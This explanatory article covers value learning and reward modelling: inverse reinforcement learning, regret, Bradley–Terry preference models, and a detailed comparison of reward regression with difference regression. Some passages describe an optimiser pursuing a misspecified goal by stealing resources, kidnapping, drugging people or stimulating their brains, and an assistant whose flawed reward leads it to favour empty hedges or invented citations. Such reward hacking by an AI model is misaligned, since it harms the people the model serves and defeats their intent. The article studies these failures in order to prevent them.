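# Value learning: fitting a reward model to known rewards or to observed best actions

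## What value learning is and what it assumes

Value learning is a proposal for getting an AI system to do what people want. The system learns a reward function from evidence about their wishes and then acts to maximise it. A reward function gives each available action a number, which is higher for actions that serve those people better. "Value" here means what people want, whereas in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, it means expected long-run reward.

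Nobody knows how to write down a complete objective, which is the obvious alternative to learning one. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a very capable system given the task of eliminating cancerous cells from a human body without harming the patient. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories, or kidnapping test subjects. Patching a goal doesn't help much either, because each patch blocks one way of scoring highly while the system goes on maximising the same score. Soares illustrates this with Bill Hibbard's 2001 suggestion to train a recogniser of happy faces, voices and gestures, then have an intelligent system produce as many positive emotions as possible. Animatronic figures would be the cheapest way to satisfy the recogniser. If the designers insist on real humans, the system can drug them, and if they forbid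 drugs, it can stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly.

Value learning tries to have an AI system learn goals that nobody can formally write down, much as trained recognisers find cats in videos although nobody can write a formal test for one. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes it as a proposed answer to the specification problem, which is to define the behaviour people would want from an AI system, as distinct from computing that behaviour. Soares adds that a system clever enough to work out what people meant would not automatically act on it, so someone has to build the system to base its choices on what it has learned.

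### Where the idea came from

Value learning has its technical root in inverse reinforcement learning, a problem Stuart Russell posed in 1998. The task is to find a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Russell wanted computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. He also argued that a reward transfers better than a copied habit, because a slight change in the surroundings can make the copied behaviour useless while the goal behind it still applies. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell's 1998 paper with observing that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

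In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of rewards under which a given way of behaving is optimal. The set is large and includes the reward that is zero everywhere. From this set, they chose a reward that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives, which made the problem a linear programme that a computer could solve. The margin loss, which requires the observed action to outscore every other by a set amount, is based on the same idea.

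*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) introduced the safety argument for value learning. Dewey argued that a reinforcement learner's goal is to maximise its expected rewards, which does not match human goals. He instead defined "value learners" as agents that can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, provided that their designers supply an idea of what counts as evidence about it. Much of the difficulty lies in meeting that condition. LessWrong's entry on *value learning* describes the agent as weighing all possible utility functions by their probability.

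Soares considered using labelled outcomes as the evidence and found several ways this could fail. One concerns what the labels refer to. For example, programmers who want diamond might label training outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the system later adopts a nuclear model of physics, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, its model of the world may contain no carbon atoms, and it may become indifferent between nearly all outcomes.

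*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned the idea into an engineering programme. The user's feedback trains a reward model, which supplies rewards to a reinforcement learner while the user continues to give feedback. This separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The programme assumes that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. If the second assumption is true, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves. Leike and colleagues call this a research direction and say that its success is not guaranteed.

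### One decision, and then a sequence

A user asks an assistant built on a language model when a certain bridge opened. That question, with everything else the assistant can see, is the context x. The assistant's possible actions are to give a sourced answer, a hedged answer or a confident fabrication. Suppose a function R*, the true reward, scores each action in each context as the people concerned would want. Here it gives the sourced answer 1.0, the hedged answer 0.6 and the fabrication −1.0.

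A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in each context, possibly at random. Its regret is the true reward it loses by comparison with the best policy:

Regret(π) = E[ maxₐ R*(x, a) − R*(x, π(x)) ]

where E averages over the contexts that arise and over any randomness in the policy. An assistant that always hedges has regret 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. One that always fabricates has regret 2.0. One that gives sourced answers four times in five and fabricates the fifth earns 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × (−1.0) = 0.6 on average, so its regret is also 0.4, the same as for constant hedging. Anyone who finds that equivalence absurd has a quarrel with the −1.0. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order, as soon as a policy can mix actions or face uncertain results.

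Many tasks are sequences of decisions in which each action affects the situations that follow. The standard description is a Markov decision process. In the version that Arora and Doshi give, it consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A state now plays the part of the context. The long-run reward of a policy from a starting state s₀ is

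V^π(s₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(sₜ)) ]

and regret is the long-run reward of the best policy minus that of the policy in question, with the true reward R* in both.

The sequence can change which action is best. Suppose that a sourced answer ends the conversation, while after a hedged answer the user asks for a source and the assistant then supplies one. With γ = 0.9, hedging first earns 0.6 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.5, against 1.0 for answering properly at once. The assistant should now hedge, although R* gives a hedge exactly the score it had before. (One might reply that a reward which pays for extra turns is a bad reward. That would be a fair criticism, and the person who wrote the numbers down would have had to foresee it.)

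### Fitting a reward, then optimising against it

Nobody can give the machine R*, so value learning has two steps. First, a learning method picks a reward model R̂ from a class of candidate functions, usually a neural network with adjustable weights, to fit the evidence. Second, an optimiser looks for a policy that scores well under R̂. For a single decision, it can take the action with the highest R̂. For a Markov decision process, it can run reinforcement learning. With a language model, it can also draw N candidate answers and keep the one with the highest R̂, a method called best-of-N.

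Arora and Doshi describe an early success of this kind. Researchers recorded an expert flying a remotely controlled helicopter and used the recordings to infer the pilot's preferences over 24 features. They then used the resulting reward to teach a helicopter advanced manoeuvres by reinforcement learning.

Distance from the true reward is a poor measure of how good a given R̂ is. Suppose that R̂ gives the sourced answer 0.7, the hedge 0.8 and the fabrication −1.0. No score is off by more than 0.3, but the hedge now scores highest and the regret is 0.4. Another reward model might give 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2. Its score for the fabrication is off by 0.8, but the assistant still picks the sourced answer and the regret is zero. For this reason, Arora and Doshi argue for comparing policies by the true long-run reward they earn. They acknowledge that this requires knowing the true reward, so researchers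 can do it in a test environment where they wrote R* themselves, but not in deployment.

The two-step recipe is also not always enough. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) calls it "learn-and-optimize" and constructs a problem in which no method can guarantee alignment if it fixes its reward function from the training data alone and then picks the best response by that function. A method that also uses samples drawn at test time can solve the same problem. The construction leaves open what happens when the method can learn a real-valued reward, which is the usual hope in value learning, so it gives reason for caution about the recipe but does not refute it.

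### Scores, best choices and comparisons

The evidence for R̂ comes in several forms, and they carry different amounts of information.

The richest feedback is a numerical reward for each sampled action. The learner sees that the hedge received 0.6 and the fabrication −1.0, and it can fit those numbers by regression, minimising the squared error between its predictions and the observed rewards. But Leike and colleagues note that humans generally do poorly when they train reinforcement learners by giving scalar rewards directly, and that the rewards people give often depend on what the agent is currently doing. For example, someone who has just read ten fabrications may give the hedge 0.9 instead of 0.6.

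Sometimes the learner sees only the best action. For example, when an expert writes a sourced answer to a user's question, the record contains only that answer. The learner can't tell from it that a hedged answer would have been nearly as good and a fabricated one terrible. This kind of evidence also requires an expert who can do the task well, and Leike and colleagues observe that following such examples does not typically lead to performance far above human level.

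Between these lies the pairwise comparison: a judge sees two answers to the same question and says which is better. It is the usual evidence for language models, and the usual way to turn it into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents it, each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ > 0, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), gives

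P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

With the true rewards of the three answers, this formula gives a probability of σ(0.4), about 0.60, that a judge prefers the sourced answer to the hedge. The probability is σ(1.6), about 0.83, for the hedge over the fabrication, and σ(2.0), about 0.88, for the sourced answer over the fabrication. So on this model a judge picks the fabrication over the sourced answer roughly one time in eight.

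Training raises the probability that R̂ gives to the judges' actual choices. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(R̂(x, chosen) − R̂(x, rejected)). Suppose the judge chose the sourced answer over the hedge. If R̂ scores the sourced answer 0.4 higher, which is the correct gap, the loss is about 0.51. If R̂ scores it 0.4 lower, the loss is about 0.91. Lambert explains that in practice, developers take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and its answer.

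The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so rewards of 11.0, 10.6 and 9.0 would yield exactly the same choices as 1.0, 0.6 and −1.0. The size of a difference can be inferred from how often judges agree. If they had preferred the sourced answer 69% of the time, the fitted gap would have been 0.8 instead of 0.4. That inference depends on the assumption that judges err in the way the formula describes. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well. That seems about right as a claim about practice, but it is much weaker than claiming that the numbers are people's values.

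### What has to be true for this to work

Leike and colleagues remark that with infinite data from the right distribution and enough model capacity, a learner can recover the correct reward function, in the extreme case by storing it as a lookup table. This offers limited reassurance because the conditions are so demanding.

Value learning assumes that there is a correct reward function to recover. This is true in a thin sense. Leike and colleagues point out that if any acceptable course of behaviour exists, so does a reward function that leads to it, namely one that rewards the agent if and only if its history so far belongs to the set of acceptable histories. But this argument takes that set as given, without showing that people have consistent wishes that could define it. Leike and colleagues also deliberately leave aside whose wishes should count and how to weigh one person's against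 another's.

The evidence also has to reflect the true reward. Anyone inferring a reward from a policy must assume something about how the two are related, as AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out. The common assumption, according to *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), is that people act effectively to get what they want. Even people who do may mislead a learner. The user for whom a hedge led on to a source, for example, might prefer the hedge because of what follows it. If the learner records that preference as reward for hedging itself, the assistant will value hedges that lead nowhere. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a similar result for a constructed example in which the human judges states by their long-run prospects and the learner treats those judgements as reward.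 The policy that is best under the learned reward earns a true reward of −1, and even slight confusion of means with ends can be enough to cause such a failure.

The class of candidate functions must contain something close to R*. Suppose the reward model can detect only whether an answer sounds confident and cites something. It must then give the same score to a sourced answer and a fabrication with an invented citation. If it is fitted by squared error to equal numbers of each, that score is the average of 1.0 and −1.0, which is zero. The hedged answer still scores 0.6, so the assistant always hedges, and no amount of further data will change that.

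Finally, the data must cover what the policy will later do. Soares retells an old machine-learning parable about a classifier trained to find tanks hidden in woods. It did very well on held-out photographs but failed on new ones, because the photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without from a sunny day, and the classifier had learned to measure brightness. The held-out photographs shared this flaw, so testing on them could not reveal it. The assistant has the same problem if its training data include no fabrications. The data then don't determine R̂ for a fabrication, and the optimiser will choose one whenever its extrapolated score is higher than the sourced answer's score.

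## Fitting a reward model by regression on known rewards

When the evidence consists of numbers, each training example gives a context, an action and a reward for that action. Fitting the reward model is then an ordinary prediction problem. Reward regression chooses the function whose predictions have the smallest average squared error:

minimise over R̂: E[ (R̂(x, a) − R*(x, a))² ], with (x, a) ∼ D

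The contexts and actions in the data come from the sampling distribution D. Errors on actions that D rarely produces add little to the average loss, and errors on actions it never produces add nothing.

Nobody can compute this expectation, because doing so would take the true reward everywhere. The learner minimises the corresponding average over a finite dataset of n examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ (R̂(xᵢ, aᵢ) − rᵢ)²

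where rᵢ is the label on example i. With enough examples from D, and a class of candidate functions that is not too rich, a function that does well on the dataset also does well on D.

### Noisy labels and the conditional mean

Labels usually differ from the true reward. Suppose that four raters score the same hedged answer 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. If the model predicts the number c for that answer, its expected squared error is

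E[(c − r)²] = (c − m)² + Var(r)

where m is the mean label. Here m is 0.6 and the variance is 0.05, so a prediction of 0.6 costs 0.05 and a prediction of 0.7 costs 0.06. The model has no influence on the variance, so its best prediction is the mean. If the class of functions has no restrictions, the learner can make this choice separately for every context and action. The minimiser is therefore the conditional mean reward, R̂(x, a) = E[r | x, a].

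When the raters' errors cancel, regression recovers the true reward, which in the example is 0.6, although no rater gave that score. Errors in the same direction do not cancel. If every rater adds 0.2 for a confident tone, the fitted model also adds 0.2, however many raters there are. A single mistake can also shift the mean. If nine raters give 0.6 and a tenth types −1.0 by mistake, the mean falls to 0.44. To guard against this, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, ask three to five annotators to compare each pair of answers, then average only the three judgements that are closest together.

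When the function class is restricted, the learner cannot choose each prediction independently. It fits the function in the class closest to the conditional mean in squared distance weighted by D, and this weighting causes much of the trouble with regression.

### Where the numbers come from

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) names three kinds of numerical label in current reward learning: human ratings, verifier scores and value estimates from search. Each can differ from the true reward in its own way.

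Human ratings come closest to asking people directly what they want. In HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, annotators score each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A regression reward model then predicts those scores. The scale is too coarse to capture some preferences. When Wang and colleagues also asked annotators which of two answers was better, with no ties allowed, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Squared error also treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, though the rating procedure doesn't guarantee that they are equal.

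According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce the ratings to a chosen and a rejected answer and train on the pair, which discards how much better the raters judged one answer to be. Meta used this information for Llama 2 by requiring a larger gap in score where the raters saw a larger gap in quality, but dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

A verifier is a program or model that checks an answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution. Its label is often 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. With such labels, developers usually replace squared error with cross-entropy, −[r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p)], where p is the predicted probability of a correct answer. The minimiser is again the conditional mean, which here is the probability of being correct. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which copy the label of the final answer onto every token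 (roughly, every word fragment) of the solution. A solution that reaches the right number through a fallacy is therefore labelled correct at every token. Similarly, a verifier that compares the bridge's opening date with a database would give a 1 to an answer with the right date and an invented source. These labels have little noise, but they cover only the part of the true reward that a program can check.

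Value estimates come from letting a model finish a task many times. In the mathematics data that Lee and colleagues use, a search procedure extends a partial solution repeatedly, scoring each continuation +1 if it ends in the correct answer and −1 if it fails. The label for a reasoning step is the average score of the continuations through it:

Q = (N₊ − N₋) / (N₊ + N₋) = 2p̂ − 1

where N₊ and N₋ count successes and failures and p̂ is the success rate. Six successes in eight attempts give Q = 0.5. If the long-run success rate is 0.75 and the attempts are independent, the standard deviation of Q over eight attempts is about 0.31, so one batch of continuations says little about small differences between steps. The label also depends on the model that does the continuing. A sound step scores badly if the model cannot build on it, and a mistaken step scores well if the model usually recovers.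 (This is "value" in the reinforcement-learning sense, so it depends on what happens after the step as well as on the step.)

Another model can also supply the labels. Lee and colleagues cite a dataset of numerical ratings from GPT-4, and in one of their own experiments the "true" rewards are the scores of existing reward models. Such labels are cheap enough to collect in the hundreds of thousands, but a reward model that fits them perfectly reproduces the other model's scores, including its errors.

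### Accurate values can give the wrong order

As in the bridge example, a reward model can be close to the true reward and still pick the wrong action, because the choice depends only on the order of the scores within a context. A reward model's error can be split into its average error over the actions in a context and the deviation of each action's error from that average. Only the deviations can change which action scores highest, but squared error includes both parts. If a reward model scores every answer to the bridge question exactly 5 too high, its mean squared error is 25 and its regret is zero.

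A reward model can reverse the order of two actions only if its errors on them differ by at least the true gap between their rewards. Small errors are therefore harmless where the best action is much better than the others. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) use this to bound regret in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. With no assumption about gaps, they show that regret is at most a constant times the cube root of the squared error. They then add a condition on how often the best action has a close rival, with a parameter α that runs from 0 (no condition) towards 1 (the best action is almost always clearly better). This raises the exponent from 1/3 to 1/(3 − 2α). For a squared error of 0.01, ignoring constants, the bound is about 0.22 without the condition, 0.1 at α = 1/2, and close to 0.01 as α approaches 1. Luo and colleagues state the condition for data in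 which people compare actions, but the bound holds for any estimate of the reward, including one from regression.

The same accuracy can be twenty times more useful in one problem than in another. When the model class is too simple, squared error may push the fit towards the wrong order, which the bound doesn't account for.

### A worked reversal

An example has two equally likely contexts and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward 1 higher than action 2 in both contexts, but every reward is 10 higher in one context than in the other. A different action appears more often in the data for each context.

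| Context | Reward of action 1 | Reward of action 2 | Share of action 1 in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low baseline | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| High baseline | 11 | 10 | 10% |

Suppose that the reward model's only input is the action, so it has to give each action one score for both contexts. By the argument about conditional means, regression sets that score to the average reward of the action in the data. Nine in ten examples of action 1 come from the low-baseline context, and nine in ten examples of action 2 come from the high-baseline context:

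score of action 1 = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2

score of action 2 = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

The fitted model picks action 2 everywhere and has a regret of 1, the largest possible in this problem. Action 2 has merely appeared in better company. (Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.)

More data will not fix the model, since 2 and 9 are already the exact averages under D. This model's mean squared error is 9. Among models that correctly score action 1 higher by 1, the one with the lowest error gives scores of 6 and 5, and its mean squared error is 25. Someone comparing the two models' errors on fresh data from the same source would therefore prefer the first, even though it always chooses the wrong action.

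Lee and colleagues, whose construction this example is based on, point out that the reversal occurs only if the baseline varies between contexts, the choice of action in the data correlates with the context, and the model class cannot represent the baseline. Removing any one of these conditions restores the right order here. A flexible model that also took the context as input would fit 1, 0, 11 and 10 exactly. If the data contained both actions equally often in each context, regression would fit 6 and 5.

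In their general version, the baseline is B in one context and 0 in the other, action 1 leads by Δ, and action 1 has probability p in the high-baseline context and 1 − p in the other. Regression gives action 1 a score of Δ + pB and action 2 a score of (1 − p)B. The order reverses whenever

(1 − 2p)B > Δ

The example meets the condition for the reversal by a wide margin, since the left side is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the right side is 1. A baseline of 1.3 would be enough to cause the reversal.

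Baselines of this kind could be large. Some questions have no satisfying answer, so a user who asks about a bereavement may rate every possible reply below the replies to a question about a recipe. If the assistant hedges mostly on the hard questions, a model that estimates difficulty poorly will attribute the low ratings to the hedging.

### Regression on differences

The baseline is the same for every action in a context, so subtracting one reward from another removes it. Difference regression fits the gaps. It requires data in groups, with at least two actions for the same context. Write Nₓ for the number of contexts, Nₐ for the number of sampled actions in each, and N = NₓNₐ for the total. The learner then minimises, averaged over contexts i and over pairs of actions j and k within each,

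[ (R̂(xᵢ, aᵢⱼ) − R̂(xᵢ, aᵢₖ)) − (rᵢⱼ − rᵢₖ) ]²

In the worked example, every pair that contains both actions has a reward difference of 1, whichever context it comes from. The fitted model therefore assigns action 1 a reward that is higher by 1, with no error, even though it cannot distinguish the contexts.

The number of pairs grows with the square of Nₐ, but the learner doesn't have to list them. Summing the squared differences over all pairs is equivalent to subtracting the average error in each context from each error and summing the squares of the results. Lee and colleagues note that this makes the amount of computation linear in the number of examples. They call the two methods value regression and value difference regression, where the value of an action is its reward.

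Even in the two-context example, differencing wastes labels that regression would use. Two actions sampled from the same context differ only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and a pair of identical actions carries no information about the gap. With eight actions per context, about 43% of contexts still contain only one of the two actions.

The fit also leaves the level of the scores undetermined. Scores of 1 and 0 fit as well as scores of 101 and 100, and the offset can vary from context to context. This doesn't affect choosing the best of several answers to one question, but it matters if the system has to decide whether the best answer is good enough to send. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) counts thresholding and filtering among the practical advantages of "pointwise" reward models, which score one image at a time. But those models train on pairwise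 preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on score differences for the same prompt, so training doesn't guarantee that a score of 3 means the same for two different prompts. Regression on absolute ratings at least fits the scores to a scale that is meant to be common to all prompts.

The baseline can also matter when actions lead to new situations. Suppose that action 2 in the low-baseline context takes the user to the high-baseline context, and action 1 doesn't. The extra 10 is then the best reason to choose action 2, but a model of immediate rewards that omits the baseline cannot account for it. Labels that include later results, such as the search values described above, avoid this problem. Lee and colleagues analyse single decisions, where it does not arise.

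### How much data each method needs

Their theory assumes that the true reward is a sum of two parts:

R*(x, a) = f*(x, a) + b*(x)

The model class contains f*, the part of R* that depends on the action, but need not contain the baseline b*. Let ε be the smallest mean squared error that any function in the class achieves against R*. In the two-context example, ε is 9, and the baseline accounts for all of it.

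Lee and colleagues bound the squared error that remains after subtracting each context's average, weighted by how often each action occurs in the data. This is the error in the gaps, the part that can affect choices, and it limits regret as long as the data cover the relevant actions. For a finite class of M functions, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds up to constant factors are

reward regression: 2ε + [ (F² + F·R_max)/Nₓ + σ²/N ] · log(M/δ)

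difference regression: [ F²/Nₓ + (σ² + F·R_max)/N ] · log(M/δ)

Here F is the largest score that any function in the class can give, R_max is the largest possible reward, and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the label noise.

The 2ε term does not shrink with more data. The bound for difference regression omits it because the baseline cancels before fitting. That bound also divides the F·R_max term by the total number of labels instead of the number of contexts, which helps when rewards are large mainly because of the baseline and each context has several labels. The F²/Nₓ term stays in both bounds. The learner can learn a lot about one question from labels for a thousand answers to it, but perhaps nothing about the next question.

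Suppose F = 1, R_max = 10, σ² = 1 and there are 1,000 contexts, with the constants from the paper restored. With ten labels per context, the expression in brackets is about 0.064 for reward regression and 0.043 for difference regression. With a hundred labels per context, these values fall to 0.062 and 0.021 respectively. A developer who already has many scored answers per prompt therefore stands to gain more from differencing.

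These are upper limits, and a method with a worse upper limit can still perform better. To show that regression can actually fail, Lee and colleagues use their reversal with p = 1/4, a baseline of three-quarters of R_max and a gap of one-eighth of R_max. The class contains only f* and the misleading function that fits the averages. Regression picks the misleading function with probability at least 1 − exp(−25Nₓ/288), which approaches 1 as the number of contexts Nₓ grows and is over 99.9% for 100 contexts. Its regret is then R_max/8. Difference regression with at least two actions per context picks the wrong function with probability at most (5/8)^Nₓ, which is less than one in ten thousand for 20 contexts.

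The guarantee for differencing covers only errors that all actions in a context share. If the class misrepresents the gaps between actions, subtraction leaves that error in place. Lee and colleagues also construct problems with this kind of misfit on which every learner's worst-case regret grows with the square root of ε. They leave open whether the split into f* and b* holds in applications to language models. This assumption seems to me to need evidence most, since a reward model that is wrong about the difficulty of a question could well be wrong about the merit of hedging on it too.

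### Why neither method wins for linear models

A linear reward model describes each context and action by d numbers, called features, and predicts a weighted sum of them. Here the comparison is less one-sided. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Lee and colleagues obtain these bounds on the same error in the gaps:

reward regression: ε + εₓd/Nₓ + ε_z d/Nₓ² + (εₐ + σ²)d/N + R_max² α₀² d/N²

difference regression: σ² d_C/N + R_max² α_C² d_C/N²

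The quantities εₓ, εₐ and ε_z describe how the misfit interacts with the features, and they vanish along with ε if the class contains the true reward. The number of feature directions that vary between actions in the same context is d_C, which is at most d. The constants α₀ and α_C measure how far the most extreme example stands out from a typical one, α₀ for the raw features and α_C for differences between actions. If either constant is large, the learner depends on a few unusual examples to estimate some weight.

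If the baseline is large and the model cannot represent it, reward regression keeps an error of ε however much data it has, so difference regression is the safer choice. If the model can represent the true reward, every ε is zero, which removes the bias and leaves only variance, the error from having a limited sample. In that case, a sharper analysis by Lee and colleagues gives reward regression a leading noise term no larger than that of difference regression. The remaining term depends on α₀ and α_C, either of which can be much larger than the other.

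The paper gives an example for each direction. In one, a single context has a common action whose only feature equals 1 and a rare action whose feature equals 2. The model predicts θ for the common action and 2θ for the rare one, so every label helps to estimate θ. Difference regression can learn only from pairs that contain both actions. If the rare action makes up 1% of the data, about 2% of pairs contain both, and α_C² is about 50 while α₀² is about 4.

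Suppose that one feature marks a rare kind of context, which makes up 1% of the data, and another distinguishes two equally common actions. Reward regression has to estimate a weight for the rare marker, although no choice depends on it, since the marker cancels when one action's reward is subtracted from another's in the same context. Here α₀² is about 50 and α_C² is 2. Both constants belong to terms that shrink with the square of N, so in large datasets they matter much less than any remaining ε.

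### The numerical experiments

To test the trade-off, Lee and colleagues built an artificial problem with a five-dimensional context and eight actions, which are the corners of a cube. The true gaps depend only on which of two opposite faces the action lies on. In each context, the data come mostly from one face and include the other with probability δ. They added a baseline of size β, which the linear model cannot represent, equally to the rewards of all actions. Each dataset had 200 contexts with eight labelled actions each. They averaged the results over eight versions of the problem, with 20 datasets for each version.

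The table gives the regret of reward regression minus that of difference regression for selected settings. A negative number means reward regression had lower regret. For comparison, the part of the reward that depends on the action has a root-mean-square size of 1.

| Size of the baseline (β) | Rarer face never sampled (δ = 0) | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.10 | Both faces equally common (δ = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
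| 0 | −0.8390 | −0.0040 | −0.0007 | −0.0001 |
| 0.25 | −0.8330 | +0.0014 | +0.0033 | +0.0000 |
| 0.5 | −0.8154 | +0.0188 | +0.0157 | +0.0002 |
| 1 | −0.7472 | +0.0813 | +0.0592 | +0.0012 |
| 2 | −0.5686 | +0.2485 | +0.1978 | +0.0045 |

With no baseline, reward regression did better than differencing in all eight versions at every δ above zero, which agrees with the theory. But the advantage was tiny. At δ = 0.02 it was 0.0040, with a 95% interval of ±0.0005, and with a baseline of 0.5 reward regression did worse by 0.0188 ± 0.0050. Wrongly choosing differencing did far less harm than wrongly choosing reward regression, except where one face was missing altogether. This may be partly because 1,600 labels is a lot for a model with 15 weights.

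The results differ in the δ = 0 column, where every sampled action in a context lies on the same face. Differences within a context then give no information about the value of the other face. Reward regression can still estimate that value by comparing reward levels across contexts, because different contexts favour different faces. Difference regression does very badly because it uses only the differences within each context. A related test kept δ at 0.02 and rotated the true reward to vary how much it depended on the rarely compared direction. The two methods had the same regret when the true reward did not depend on that direction, and reward regression did better as soon as it did. Variation among the actions therefore helps only if it lies in a direction the true reward depends on.

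A practitioner rarely knows β or δ, so Lee and colleagues also tried a weighted mixture of the two losses. They chose the weight by checking predictions on contexts left out of the fit. They scored those predictions by difference loss because ordinary squared error would give a better score to a model that absorbed the baseline, as it did in the two-context example (an error of 9 rather than 25). At every δ above zero, the mixture performed nearly as well as the better of the two methods. At δ = 0 it did worse, because the check relied on the same comparisons that were missing from the training data. I think this is the most useful practical result in the paper, though it comes from an artificial problem.

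Their test with a language model used 1,000 prompts from seven public datasets and 1,000 answers to each from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Three existing reward models supplied the labels, one at a time. Linear scorers took the language model's internal representation of each answer as input. They were trained on 800 prompts and tested on picking the best of the 1,000 answers to each of the other 200. With 64 or more labelled answers per training prompt, difference regression had lower regret under all three reward models. At 512 answers, regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower. Few human rating projects could collect 64 labels per prompt, so the finding applies mainly to automatic labels. The experiment also doesn't show whether baselines caused the difference.

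A further experiment, on competition mathematics, gives very little evidence about which training method is better. It used a scorer to guide a search through reasoning steps, and trained the scorer either directly on search values or on preferences derived from them. With linear scorers, the preference-trained version solved 16 of 100 test problems and the value-trained version solved 15. With small neural networks, they solved 13 and 10. Each method had only one search run, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

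### Other comparisons of pointwise and pairwise training

The earlier studies that Lee and colleagues cite as motivation for their analysis also give mixed results on which method is better. Guan and colleagues (2025) found that training on preference pairs gave better accuracy in mathematical reasoning than regression on search values. Christiano and colleagues (2017) found that neither preference training nor regression consistently gave better play in Atari games. In ranking experiments by Pahikkala and colleagues (2013), the better method depended on the kernel, the function that measures how similar two examples are.

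*From Scores to Preferences* (2025) concerns speech quality, which is traditionally labelled with a mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings. Lee and colleagues built several kinds of reward model on Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model, and report that pairwise training ordered speech samples more accurately than regression on the scores did. This test favours pairwise training, which optimises something close to ordering accuracy, but it is still relevant if the system's job is to choose between samples.

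The comparison by Wang and colleagues suggests the opposite. They collected ratings and preferences on the same prompts and answers, because earlier comparisons had varied the data along with the training method. They trained every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two answers higher.

| Training | RewardBench score |
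|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Bradley–Terry on preferences | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighting each pair by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| The weighted version, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7 |

Regression on helpfulness scored 1.5 points higher than plain Bradley–Terry on a test of ranking answers, although it had never trained on explicit comparisons. It led on difficult chat and safety, while Bradley–Terry led on reasoning, 97.9 to 95.8. Most of the overall lead disappeared once the pairwise loss took account of how strongly annotators preferred one answer, so part of plain Bradley–Terry's disadvantage came from lacking that information. Training the regression model further on pairs worked better than either method alone, and then extrapolating the model's weights brought the score to 94.1.

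This comparison differs from the one in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, where both methods use the same numbers and differ only in whether they subtract them. Here the annotators answered two different questions, and Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that turning ratings into preferences gave comparatively poor Bradley–Terry models. Their data also have only two answers per prompt, so differencing can gain little of the advantage it gets from many labels in the same context.

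*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that reward models trained as classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models on the HelpSteer and UltraFeedback datasets, where an existing reward model's scores were treated as the true rewards. It also reports that comparing answers to different prompts gave better training data than comparing answers to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts should be harmful when the baseline is large, because subtracting one reward from the other doesn't cancel the baselines of different prompts. The gain from these comparisons was significant when the answers to each prompt were very similar, much as reward regression did best in the cube experiment when the data rarely contained both faces.

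## Fitting a reward model when only the best action is observed

Regression and pairwise training both need a judge to score answers or compare them. Often, though, the only evidence is a record of what a competent person did, such as an expert's sourced answer to the bridge question or a driver's route home. The learner then has contexts x and observed actions a*, but no rewards to regress on.

The learner could make up labels by giving every observed action a reward of 1. But a model that scores every possible action 1, including fabrications, fits those labels perfectly. Labelling all the other actions 0 would rule that model out, but it would also give a hedge the same reward as a fabrication, and the record contains no evidence that they are equally bad.

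If the expert chose well, the record does support a weaker claim, which is that the observed action scores at least as high as every alternative:

R̂(x, a*) ≥ R̂(x, a) for every action a

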